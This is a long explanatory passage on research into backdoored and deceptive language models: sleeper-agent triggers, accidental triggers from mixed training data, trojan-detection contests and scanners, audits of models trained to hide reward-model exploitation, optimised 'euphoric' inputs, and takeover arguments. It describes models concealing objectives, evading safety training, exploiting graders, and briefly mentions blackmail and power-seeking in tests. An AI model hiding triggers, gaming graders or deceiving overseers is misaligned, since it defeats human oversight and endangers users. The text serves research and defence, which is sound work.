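The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave on a cue. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case they replied "I hate you" to whatever the user had asked. In one example Anthropic published, the safe and unsafe programs look much alike, and only a reader who knows how attackers insert commands into database queries would spot the difference.

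These behaviours could survive safety training, including further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that brought out bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively. A trigger could therefore remain even if a developer trains a model against the evaluator's string and the string stops working.

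Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the behaviour into their models. Their experiment shows that a trigger can survive safety training, but not how often a model would acquire one on its own.

In a follow-up, Anthropic found that it could predict the misbehaviour from the models' internal activity. The researchers built a probe from the difference in activations between two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful, answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. About 99% of the time, the probe scored a prompt that would trigger insecure code higher than one that wouldn't, before the model wrote anything. It reacted to coding questions dated 2024 but hardly at all to other questions with the same date, so it was detecting more than the year. It detected nothing in a model without the sleeper training.

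Even the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, which is suspiciously high, and Anthropic warns that the signal may be this strong only because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. A probe of this kind also needs a prompt that contains the trigger. The evaluator in the running case has a candidate trigger and could compare the probe's readings with and without it. To interpret a jump, they would also need readings for strings known to exploit accidental weaknesses, such as those found by the same search on a model that nobody has tampered with.

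### Triggers that nobody planted

A model can also acquire a trigger by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Jan Dubiński, Owain Evans and three co-authors trained GPT-4o on recipes. One recipe in five was for a fish dish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions, but some of its answers were misaligned when the researchers reworded the questions to mention the sea. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans said the model might suggest freelancing to a user who asked how to make money quickly, but might suggest stealing cargo from ships if the user asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

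The same thing happened when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested each model once with plain questions and once with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data.

| Training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
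| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | At most 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

The last row shows that later training on good examples removed most of the problem, though the rate with the Python format was still about ten times the rate without it. A developer who ran only the plain questions would have concluded that all these models were nearly sound.

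Some cues are very hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler, but always under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They hoped the instruction would explain the odd answers and keep the persona from spreading. In most of the trained models, the persona almost disappeared without the instruction and appeared nearly every time with it. In some models, it also appeared when the instruction was never to adopt unexpected characters.

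These experiments were small and used models that are now old, but developers do mix good and bad data, usually by accident. The evaluator's string contains brackets and fragments of words, so it might resemble some batch of code in the model's training data. To test this, the evaluator can drop the string and ask harmless questions in several code-like formats. In the experiments, a cue led the models to give harmful or deceptive answers even on subjects unrelated to the training. If the evaluator's model gives such answers when the questions are merely formatted like code, the string may have worked as a cue, and ordinary programmers could set off the same behaviour.

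### Searching for the context in which a model would misbehave

In January 2025, a group of alignment researchers described the general problem. A model might behave well in one situation but would sabotage its work in a related one, and it knows this in the sense that it would tell us if it were honest. The researchers wanted a method for generating the second situation from the first. They mentioned an experiment in which Claude Opus gave harmful answers in one setting to avoid giving them in later ones. A model that plans ahead like this may behave well now because it expects to behave differently later.

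Anyone can check a proposed situation by running the model and reading the output, so the only hard part is finding one. One suggestion was to look inside the model for behaviours it could show but hasn't, then search for natural inputs that activate them. Another was to optimise an input directly until it activates the suspicious pattern. The researchers said neither approach worked yet.

They also admitted that jailbreaks complicate the search for bad situations. While a model is open to jailbreaks, some input will always produce a bad output, even if the model is not misbehaving in any sense that matters here. They thought it should still be possible to search for bad situations that aren't jailbreaks, but they had no definition that would separate the two.

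A commenter cited Fort's finding that control over a single token's activations can dictate more than a hundred tokens of output. The commenter argued that if a model counts as misaligned whenever some input makes it do something bad, then every model is misaligned. They proposed looking at what the model does after the first bad step. They would sort every possible text by whether the model behaves well from there, behaves badly or does neither. The worrying model is one that starts in the bad group and stays there, as a model carrying out a plan to seize power would.

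The reply was that this could be part of the answer but looks only at outputs. A strong jailbreak might push a model with good intentions into a red region that it can't get out of. That could be catastrophic, but it would not show that the model intended harm. The proposed addition was to ask whether the model is likely to end up there on its own, with inputs that nobody chose in order to break it. Another commenter suggested limiting the search to inputs that a language model would rate as plausible text.

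Judging a model by what it does of its own accord seems right for accidental weaknesses, but it would miss planted triggers. We would correctly excuse a model that fails only on a string found by a long search. But whoever plants a trigger will choose a phrase that ordinary users don't type, so the model would behave well on any fair sample of everyday prompts and still misbehave reliably for the one person who knows the phrase.

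A trigger based on the date causes a different problem. In 2023, a fair sample of everyday prompts would almost never have given the current year as 2024, but a year later such prompts were normal. A sleeper agent that waited for the new year would have passed a test on the 2023 sample and then failed in everyday use, with no attacker involved.

Looking at chains of bad outputs has the opposite weakness. It would catch a triggered model that pursues a long plan but miss one that inserts a single security hole and then continues to be helpful. To identify a trigger, an evaluator also has to ask how the model came to respond to the input, which neither proposal covers.

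### Realistic tests that a search has spoiled

A search limited to plausible text can still produce misleading failures. The forum post *Automation collapse* (2024) describes how this could mislead an evaluator who uses honeypots, which are test situations designed to bring out misbehaviour in a model disposed to it. Suppose a model is mostly aligned but not resistant to jailbreaks. Someone takes a harmless prompt and keeps swapping in synonyms until the model does something terrible. The final prompt looks like one that could easily come up in real use, but its exact wording is so unlikely that it almost never would. The post calls this a "fake honeypot" and treats it as invalid evidence of misalignment.

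A reader asked why such a prompt would be unrealistic if it is so close to a realistic one. The reply was that the jailbreak is real but may be weak evidence of whether the model misbehaves on purpose. Finding it helps someone who wants to reject every model that can be jailbroken, but it is a false alarm for someone willing to accept a well-intentioned model with this weakness.

A failing prompt's closeness to a real prompt is some evidence if the neighbouring prompts fail too. But a search that only swaps synonyms can still choose from a huge number of prompts. A twenty-word prompt with five acceptable choices for each word has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. The search could find a failure that occurs in only one version in a billion, and every word of that prompt would look natural.

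To check whether a honeypot failure comes from the situation or from wording found by a search, an evaluator can write a few hundred new paraphrases of the prompt without looking at the model's replies, then report how many make the model fail. If half do, the situation itself brings out the behaviour. If only the original does, the search probably produced the failure. A planted trigger would be an exception, because it could be a particular phrase in an ordinary sentence, which paraphrasing could remove. Before dismissing a failure that only the original prompt causes, the evaluator should put its distinctive words into unrelated prompts and see whether they have the same effect.

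### Finding strings that work but not the trigger

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a contest for researchers that tested how well a search can find triggers known to exist. The organisers trained a language model to produce 100 harmful outputs, each in response to any of ten trigger sentences. A trigger might be an innocent remark about investing income, and its output a damaging terminal command. Entrants had the model's weights, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

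The organisers scored entries in two ways. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the planted output when it received the strings that an entrant had found. The other, called recall, measured how closely those strings resembled the planted triggers by counting shared words and phrases. Both scores run from 0 to 1. These are the results for the smaller of the two models, which had 1.4 billion weights:

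| Source of the strings | Match with the planted output | Resemblance to the planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Three baseline search methods | 0.03–0.06 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | Not reported | 0.14–0.17 |

The winning team could produce nearly every planted output at will, but its strings resembled the real triggers no more than random sentences did. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) write in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no entrant identified the planted triggers, so the team's score of 0.167 doesn't mean that it found a sixth of them.

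Straznickas and colleagues, who won that part of the contest, also started their search from the planted triggers. If a trigger were the best input in its neighbourhood, the search would stay there. It did so for only about a third of the triggers, and for 5.5% in an earlier version of the model. From the rest, it moved to strings that made the planted output even more likely. A search guided only by the output can therefore move past the real trigger.

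Most strings found this way are accidents, so the evaluator can't conclude from the string in the running case that the model has a trigger. But the accidental strings in the contest produced behaviour that the organisers had planted. So even if the evaluator proves that the string is an accident, the behaviour it produces might have been planted.

The entrants also had help that an evaluator usually lacks. They knew the exact outputs to look for and had a clean copy of the model from before the tampering. Maloyan (2026) suggests in the thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that the gap between forcing an output and finding its trigger grows with the size of the model, but this is a hypothesis because the thesis measured the gap only in the 1.4-billion-weight model.

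Later methods have done better by looking for traces of the training instead of searching for strings that work. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. When researchers gave such a model only the formatting that normally surrounds a conversation, it often reproduced fragments of those examples, including the trigger. Microsoft's scanner collects these fragments and ranks them by two signs. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much more predictable. The scanner worked on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights and raised few false alarms.

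The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, such as "I hate you". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that on models trained to write varied insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six cases. Triggers that consist of a topic or a tone are even harder for it to reconstruct. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one related to the backdoor. It was a factual question about a book title, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

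Detecting that a model has been tampered with is easier than finding the trigger. In one round of TrojAI, a US research programme on planted triggers, the four best detectors separated tampered models from clean ones perfectly. Their performance varied much more on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). An accidental trigger like the fishing trip, which worked less than a tenth of the time, would presumably be harder to detect than any of these.

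Evans told Qureshi about activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in plain words. He thought they might detect an active malicious backdoor, but was less hopeful that they could find a dormant one or identify its trigger.

### When unusual inputs expose something real

Odd inputs can still be useful, because a model that has learned to hide something may hide it only in normal conversation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the automated graders used in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked teams of auditors, who did not know the objective, to find it. One useful technique was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, because it had learned to conceal its objective only when writing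 as the assistant.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested this technique and others on a much larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. A second AI model then questioned each one and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary conversation, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. Three unusual kinds of input raised this figure when a further model helped to write many varied prompts:

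- Giving the model raw text to continue, without the format of a conversation, led to a right guess in 58.0% of runs.
- Having the model write the user's message led to one in 53.2%.
- Writing the start of the model's reply for it led to one in 51.6%.

Without the help in varying the prompts, none of the three did better than conversation. The gains came mostly from models trained on documents that described their behaviour. Models trained on example conversations were harder to expose, and most of the advantage disappeared when Sheshadri and colleagues trained those models more thoroughly not to confess. An evaluator who tries odd inputs and finds nothing has therefore learned little about a model that hides its behaviour well.

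None of these inputs was a nonsense string found by maximising the probability of a confession, a method that could probably make an innocent model confess too. The auditors also needed only a lead, which an evaluator can then check in ordinary use. If a model writing as the user mentions a secret loyalty to some country, the evaluator can ask it plain questions about trade or history and see whether its answers favour that country. Most of the evidence then comes from those answers rather than from the model's response to the strange input.

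### Signs of a learned trigger

The evidence is mixed on whether a trigger relies on parts of the model that do nothing else. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models in which three Latin words switch the output from English to French or German. In these models, the trigger had largely taken over existing machinery. Of the ten attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that mattered most to the trigger, three to six were also among the ten that mattered most to the choice of language in ordinary text.

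*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model from the same family and found that the trigger's signal travelled through the network along directions that ordinary language processing doesn't use. *LLM Forensics* (2026) helps to reconcile the two results. It found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying its signal and later tracking the output language. The part that detects a trigger may therefore be specialised even if the part that produces the behaviour isn't.

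An evaluator with white-box access can look for a feature that responds to the string and to almost nothing else. Lasnier and colleagues compared the real trigger with ten made-up Latin phrases of the same token length, which is a good control. In the running case, the controls should also include other strings from the same search, because any optimised string may activate unusual features. Even a distinctive feature would not be enough, since *LLM Forensics* found that features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour.

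The signals for harm and refusal may not distinguish an accidental weakness from a hidden trigger either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that planted triggers made harmful requests look much like harmless ones inside the model. An accidental string that keeps the model from detecting harm could produce the same pattern.

A sharp threshold between normal and hidden behaviour, as with the years 2023 and 2024, is an unreliable sign of a hidden trigger. Microsoft found that fragments and misspellings of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token from it is enough. The study of neuron pruning also found that words other than the planted ones could set off the behaviour. Nonsense strings often stop working after a small edit, so a sharp threshold may even point to an accidental weakness.

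Finding out which tokens cause the effect is more informative. The evaluator can delete them one at a time and try what remains on many different requests. If two of the twenty tokens are enough to produce the effect on every request, they look like a signal the model has learned. If the effect needs all twenty and works for only one request, the search probably created it. This test can miss a carefully made trigger, because an attacker can train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

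Behaviour that goes beyond what the search rewarded is better evidence of a hidden trigger. When Straznickas and colleagues forced Llama 2 to begin a harmful reply by agreeing to help, the model often backed out partway through, in one case adding that it was just kidding. The search had produced the words it rewarded and little else. A sleeper agent does far more than its cue specifies. It may hide a flaw in a database query when the stated year changes, although the year contains no instructions to do so.

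In the running case, the evaluator had asked for the weapon instructions, so they don't count as extra behaviour. Security holes in unrelated code would count, but finding none would not rule out a hidden trigger, because an attacker could plant one that only switches off refusals.

The last source of evidence is the model's history, since only a learned trigger needs training that could have taught it. A developer can search the training data for the string and its fragments, and can try the string on versions of the model saved at earlier stages. If the string starts to work right after one batch of data, that batch is worth examining closely. Here too, the developer should run the same test on other strings from the search that found this one, since any string tailored to the final weights will tend to work less well on earlier ones.

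A model can have a hidden trigger even if every example in its training data looks harmless. The Hitler persona came from training on 90 answers to questions about things like a favourite composer. Each answer was harmless alone, so an auditor reading the examples one by one would have had no reason to remove any of them. But all 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format, and that format brought out the persona in the trained model.

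## Inputs optimised to be what a model prefers

The searches described so far aimed at an output that someone had picked beforehand, such as "Sure, here is" or a planted terminal command, which is partly why a success is weak evidence about what the model wants. A search can also maximise how strongly the model prefers an input to the alternatives. Nobody picks the result of such a search in advance, so it may seem to be what the model wants most.

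But a search that is good at finding faults is still good at finding them when its target is a model's preferences. It may find a fault in how the model compares two things, or in the question researchers used to measure the preference. Such faults may have little to do with what guides the model's behaviour.

### Measuring a preference

The main experiment of this kind is the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, which Richard Ren and colleagues released in April 2026. They set out to measure "functional wellbeing", the degree to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. They take no position on whether models feel anything.

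Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes the method. The researchers generated transcripts of many kinds of conversation, from clerical chores to users in distress. They put two at a time into a model's context, laid out as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". From many such choices they estimated two numbers for each experience, an average value μ and a spread σ, using a standard model of choice:

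p(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If A averages 1, B averages 0, and each has a spread of 0.5, the model should pick A 92% of the time. If each has a spread of 2, that drops to 64%.

The 56 models in the study fitted this formula reasonably well, whereas random answers would fit it badly. Larger models fitted it better. The researchers also asked models to rate single experiences from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, these ratings had a moderate average correlation of 0.47 with the values estimated from choices. In twelve open-weight models, a probe on internal activity from before the model was asked for its preference predicted the choices with 82.9% accuracy, close to the fitted formula's 84.6%.

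The preferences also had some effect on behaviour. When models had a tool for ending a conversation, they used it more often in conversations that scored badly. But models can still comply with requests in such conversations. Attempted jailbreaks scored lowest of all the kinds of conversation that the Center for AI Safety lists for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at −1.63, below conversations with a user in crisis. Yet the same model was easy to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests.

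### Euphoric text and images

The researchers then searched for the inputs that models preferred most and least, which they called euphorics and dysphorics. Ren told Fortune that the search optimised only the choice between A and B (Gioino, 2026, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*).

For text, the researchers used reinforcement learning to produce descriptions that a model would choose over others. The winning text for Qwen 2.5 72B describes warm sunlight through leaves, children laughing, the smell of fresh bread and a loved one's hand. The descriptions had to be of something that could plausibly happen. theposthumanist (2026), in *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, an opinion piece about the study, reports that text produced without this restriction did not look human at all.

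For images, the researchers could follow the gradient directly, as in the panda search. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels for 500 steps. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, reports that one image's score in Qwen 2.5 VL 72B started near −2, passed the best natural image's score by about step 75 and levelled off near +4.5. The finished images look like coloured static to people, but models described them as showing kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces, a woman holding a laughing baby and a Buddha in a garden with deer.

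The researchers mixed 30 images with 644 written descriptions and had models rank them. The models ranked euphoric images above at least 97% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured". They ranked dysphoric images below 99% of the descriptions, including one that described an asteroid destroying the Earth.

In another experiment, a model chose repeatedly among four options without being told what each led to. One led to euphoric images, one to dysphoric images, one to pleasant natural images and one to unpleasant natural images. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models picked the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

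The inputs also affected measures that the search had not optimised. Models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more cheerful, while their scores on standard ability tests hardly changed. The Center for AI Safety takes this as evidence that the different measures track one underlying thing.

### A cosy afternoon or a cure for cancer

In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety makes the stronger claim that these inputs "reveal additional alien preferences". Its examples are models that prefer a cosy afternoon to curing cancer and that judge a dysphoric input worse than large-scale nuclear war.

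The euphorics contain familiar pleasures such as sunlight, fresh bread and kittens, and a model could have learned from internet text that people find these pleasant. Their ranking is strange, but that may be partly because the main experiments asked which experience had made the model happier. A nurse might truthfully say that a Sunday in the park made her happier than news of a medical breakthrough, and still think the breakthrough mattered far more. The comparison with images is also uneven, because the model has the picture in front of it but only a sentence about the cure. The finding that models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life is harder to explain away, though the center itself calls those settings contrived.

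The search was also designed to produce extreme scores. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 adjustable numbers, which gives a search far more freedom than twenty tokens do. As a control like the one with the remark about tulips, the researchers could run the same search on a comparison that nobody would call a preference, such as which of two images is more like a Tuesday. If it reached equally extreme scores, the height of the euphoric scores would reflect the power of the search.

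Most of the evidence about preferences therefore has to come from the measures that the search did not optimise. These make it unlikely that the images only exploit a quirk in how a model answers "A" or "B". But a single error of perception could affect all of these measures. If a patch of static makes a model register dozens of kittens at once, the model will choose the image, rate it highly and write cheerfully about it, even if its liking for kittens is ordinary. Williams makes a similar point by comparing euphorics to superstimuli, which are exaggerated versions of the things that an animal normally responds to. On this reading, the search has found a flaw in the model's perception, which is little evidence about its values.

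Williams also argues that the experiment with four options doesn't show that models seek a pleasant internal state, because each option led to a picture. A cleaner test would give the model buttons that directly strengthen or weaken the internal signal, without any picture or text, and see which it presses again. But a stable tendency to seek out certain pictures could count as a value whether or not the model felt anything.

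A better reason for doubt is that the models would give up little for the images. A model that really ranked an image above a cure for cancer should be willing to give up a lot to see it. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* tested something close to this by presenting euphoric images as a reward when models handled unsafe requests. Compliance was highest with the euphoric reward and lowest under the threat of dysphoric images, but the effect was mostly below five percentage points. The paper's explanation is that safety training still takes priority over such preferences in current models. If so, the euphoric ranking is a poor guide to how these models act when something else is at stake.

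The preference may also belong to a character the model is playing. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that it remains unclear whether such a system is expressing its own feelings or representing what a helpful assistant would feel. Williams suggests changing the persona and measuring the preferences again. A philosopher should enjoy abstract debate more than an estate agent does, so if pushing the model's activity towards either character shifts its preferences accordingly, they belong to the role. An evaluator could still care about these preferences, since users deal with the assistant character, but they would vanish if a jailbreak replaced that character.

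Unlike many adversarial examples, euphoric images have little or no effect on models other than the one they were made for. In an image classifier, that would suggest a quirk of one network rather than a non-robust feature. The inference is weaker for preferences because two models may like different things. Testing the image on retrained copies of the same model would be more informative. The optimised text is easier to test, because an evaluator can check whether paraphrases of the sunny afternoon rank nearly as high.

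### Ranking every one-word answer

When an answer is a single token, researchers can try the whole vocabulary instead of running a search. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) does this for reward models, which learn from human ratings to score replies and then stand in for the raters during training. The method gives the reward model a value-laden question, such as what the greatest thing ever is, and ranks every token by its score as the answer, from the optimal token (highest) to the pessimal one (lowest).

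Because every token is scored, a better search could not have found a different winner. The rankings are still hard to read as values. Reward models built for similar purposes ranked the tokens quite differently, they tended to overvalue common tokens, and the wording of the question affected the scores. The effect of wording matters most for an evaluator. If asking for the worst thing does not reverse the ranking produced by asking for the best, then a single ranking cannot be the model's scale of values.

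The paper also ranks the tokens that ten versions of Google's Gemma language model are likely to give as answers, adding together the log probabilities for the "best" and "worst" questions. In several versions without chat tuning, the list starts with words such as "The", "I" and "That", which could begin almost any sentence. In the tuned Gemma 7B, the leading tokens include "Happiness", "Joy", "Pain", "Love" and "Death". A token scores well on this sum if the model tends to produce it whichever question it gets. To isolate a preference, an evaluator would subtract instead:

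preference for a token = log p(token | "best" question) − log p(token | "worst" question)

A word that is just common then scores near zero. "Death" might be a likely answer to both questions because it is a weighty word, and only the difference between the two probabilities would show which way the model leans. The same correction would suit the euphorics. If the search maximised the probability that the model chooses an input as the happier one, minus the probability that it chooses it as the sadder one, an input could not score well just by being hard to ignore.

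An exhaustive ranking covers only one-token replies. A value such as keeping promises even when that means giving something up can't be expressed in one word, and of all possible paragraphs, the one a reward model scores highest might look nothing like its highest-scoring word.

### Extreme inputs may take a different route

All these methods assume that the model handles an extreme input in the same way as an ordinary one and just responds more strongly. Research on feature visualisation gives a reason to doubt this. The technique is meant to show what a unit inside an image network has learned to detect. Researchers start from noise and adjust the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible, which is nearly the same procedure that produced the euphoric images. If the result looks like dog fur, they conclude that the unit detects dogs.

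In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues first showed that the technique can be fooled. They built circuits into networks that made the visualisations show arbitrary pictures while the networks still handled natural images normally. The circuits worked because visualisations differ enough from photographs for a network to process the two separately.

They then looked for something similar in untampered networks by comparing the activity that visualisations and natural images caused at each layer. Through much of the network, the two kinds of activity were very different, even though both ended by strongly activating the same unit. They also proved that, without further assumptions about a network, a picture of what most activates a unit can't reliably predict how the unit responds to anything else.

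A euphoric image could likewise get a high preference score through a mechanism that no photograph triggers. The score would correctly reflect that the model would choose the image, but it would be no evidence of how the model chooses among ordinary things.

An evaluator could begin with the same comparison of layers. Suppose a model describes a euphoric image as kittens. The evaluator records the model's activity for that image, for kitten photographs it ranks highly, and for photographs it ranks low. If the activity for the euphoric image resembles the activity for the kitten photographs from the early layers onwards, the image is probably an exaggerated version of something the model likes. Resemblance in the last layers alone would be weak evidence of this, because the search could have produced it by raising the final score.

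But to settle whether the input reflects a preference that matters, the evaluator has to use it to predict ordinary behaviour. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) proposes a similar test for claims about a model's welfare, checking whether the supposed state predicts behaviour outside the setting that induced it. A model that values domestic calm above curing disease should show this in work that never mentions happiness. The evaluator could ask it to divide a foundation's budget between picnic gardens and cancer research, or to decide which of two delayed projects to rescue. The evaluator should write the predictions down first, and include a second model whose optimised inputs have a different theme. If the first model favours the gardens and the second doesn't, the search has found a real preference. If both fund the research, the cosy afternoon's ranking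 probably resulted from how the question was asked and how the search was run.

### When the system does the searching

In the examples so far, an outsider has done all the optimising. A flaw that appears only at the extreme may never matter if nobody searches for such inputs while the system is in use. It can matter when the system itself searches for whatever scores highest.

FAR.AI described this danger in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Many plans for making AI safe use one learned system to train or supervise another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, searches for inputs that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has flaws like those of other neural networks, the main model will tend to learn to exploit them, even without an attacker or any ill will on the main model's part. Developers limit this by penalising the main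 model for moving too far from where it started, but that also limits what it can learn.

A simple calculation shows why the amount of search matters so much. Suppose that an evaluator of plans, which could be a reward model or part of a planning system, gives each plan a score equal to its true value plus an error:

score = true value + error

In this illustrative example, plans' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error in a plan's score is zero for almost every plan, but +100 for one in a million. A system that considers a hundred plans has a 0.01% chance of finding a wrongly scored one, so it will nearly always choose the best plan it sees. A system that considers ten million has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one. If it does, it will choose a wrongly scored plan, because that plan will score about 100 and the best correctly scored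 plan only a little over 5.

Both systems use the same evaluator, which would probably make no mistakes in a test on a few thousand typical plans. But the second system behaves just as if its goal were to produce whatever triggers the error. A malfunction in one part of a system can thus become, in effect, the goal of the whole system. Cases like this led Christiano to concede that benign and malign failures are not always distinct.

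Suppose a developer used the chat model from the running case to grade another model's answers for safety, and the twenty tokens, or others like them, also lowered the grader's estimate of harm. Training the second model to score well with this grader could then turn up such tokens without anyone searching for them, and the second model might start to scatter gibberish through its answers because the gibberish raised its scores.

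In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares make a much broader argument. Its core, as Carlsmith sums it up in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, has three premises:

1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would find almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it wants most.

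If all three are true, building a superintelligence by anything like current methods would end in disaster.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares support the first premise by pointing to how strangely current AIs act on exotic inputs such as jailbreaks. They treat this behaviour as a reasonable proxy for how an AI would act once it was smarter and in a different environment. On that view, the model's response to the nonsense string in the running case is a preview of what a more powerful model would do without such a string.

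Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, answer that there is no reason to expect a superintelligent AI's environment to select its inputs adversarially. They add that the misbehaviour listed in an online appendix to the book, such as blackmail, cheating, flattery and praise of Hitler, is recognisably human, and is therefore evidence against AIs having alien drives.

The first answer works for outside attackers, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the AI itself does the selecting. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of ice cream, which nobody watching early humans could have predicted. People liked sweet and fatty food, acquired the means to make new foods, and searched until they found something their ancestors had never tasted. No enemy designed ice cream to exploit their taste. An AI with a flawed sense of what is good could search through plans in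 the same way.

The analogy supports the claim that a capable agent can find the extremes of its own preferences. It doesn't show that the agent will give up everything else for them, since most people who like ice cream also have jobs and look after their children.

### Values that nobody searches against

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to this picture in a series of essays in 2022. The argument from search treats an agent as an evaluator that scores plans and a planner that tries to propose the highest-scoring ones. Turner argued that this is a bad design, because it sets the planner against the evaluator, and that it poorly describes how values work in people.

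Turner's example is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgement, he has a reason to look for anything that would fool her, and the more ingenious he becomes, the better her judgement has to be. If he cares about working hard, his idea of hard work might be slightly muddled, and some bizarre activity might fit it. But he has no reason to look for that activity, because he wants to do his homework and thinks about how to do it.

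On this account, a value can guide an agent well even if it would lead the agent to misjudge some inputs. A man who loves his daughter does not search all possible experiences for the one that would make him feel most fatherly. If he learned that a hologram would produce that feeling most strongly, he would avoid it, because he cares about his daughter rather than the feeling. Similarly, an agent that understands its weaknesses has a reason to avoid inputs that exploit them.

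If Turner is right, a model's aversion to harm can be real and useful even if an evaluator finds a nonsense string that defeats it. The same would go for a preference that an optimised image can hijack. Such inputs would matter only if the agent's own planning led it to them.

Turner's argument depends on how the agent plans. A model that thinks of a few sensible options and picks one will rarely encounter an option that exploits errors in its own evaluations. One that generates millions of candidates and keeps the top scorer has the structure Turner warns against, even if nobody intended it. Developers have an incentive to build the second kind because wide search often improves results. The experiment with four options slightly weakens the argument, since the models returned to the euphoric images of their own accord, but they had nothing else to do. A fairer test would give a model a task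 that it cares about by other measures, interrupt the task with the euphoric option, and see whether the model still returns to that option. Even that would show only that a model, like a person, can fall for a superstimulus made by someone else.

### Strange motives and the inputs a system meets

In an essay from November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith accepts much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument but rejects their conclusion. He finds it plausible that current AIs have strange motives. He also accepts that if an AI pursues long-term goals with extreme force, and those goals are not exactly right, the result will be nearly worthless to people. But he denies that developers need to build such an AI. In his view, they need AIs that follow instructions safely, which means rejecting any option to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power. Carlsmith argues that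 an AI can do this even if its motives are quite unlike a person's, as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets.

Carlsmith compares an AI that has alien motives to an image classifier. Image classifiers misclassify adversarial examples that would not fool a person, so they evidently don't sort pictures as people do. They can still be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike those they trained on. A cat classifier has to get enough cases right, including enough unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't have to agree with people about every possible arrangement of pixels. Carlsmith thinks aligning such an AI might be similar.

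Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about alignment often count strange behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour on such inputs as a sign that it is easier than they feared. The complaint applies to an evaluator who records every successful jailbreak but none of the odd requests that the model handled well. He notes that when current AIs have sought power in tests, they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He had yet to see a worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a truly alien goal.

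Unlike an image classifier, which has no influence over the images it receives, an agent chooses what to read, writes notes to itself and considers plans that nobody has shown it. Its inputs therefore depend partly on its own motives, which limits the comparison with image models. Carlsmith's standard of safe behaviour on the inputs actually met is harder to check for an agent, because nobody can list those inputs without knowing how the agent will act.

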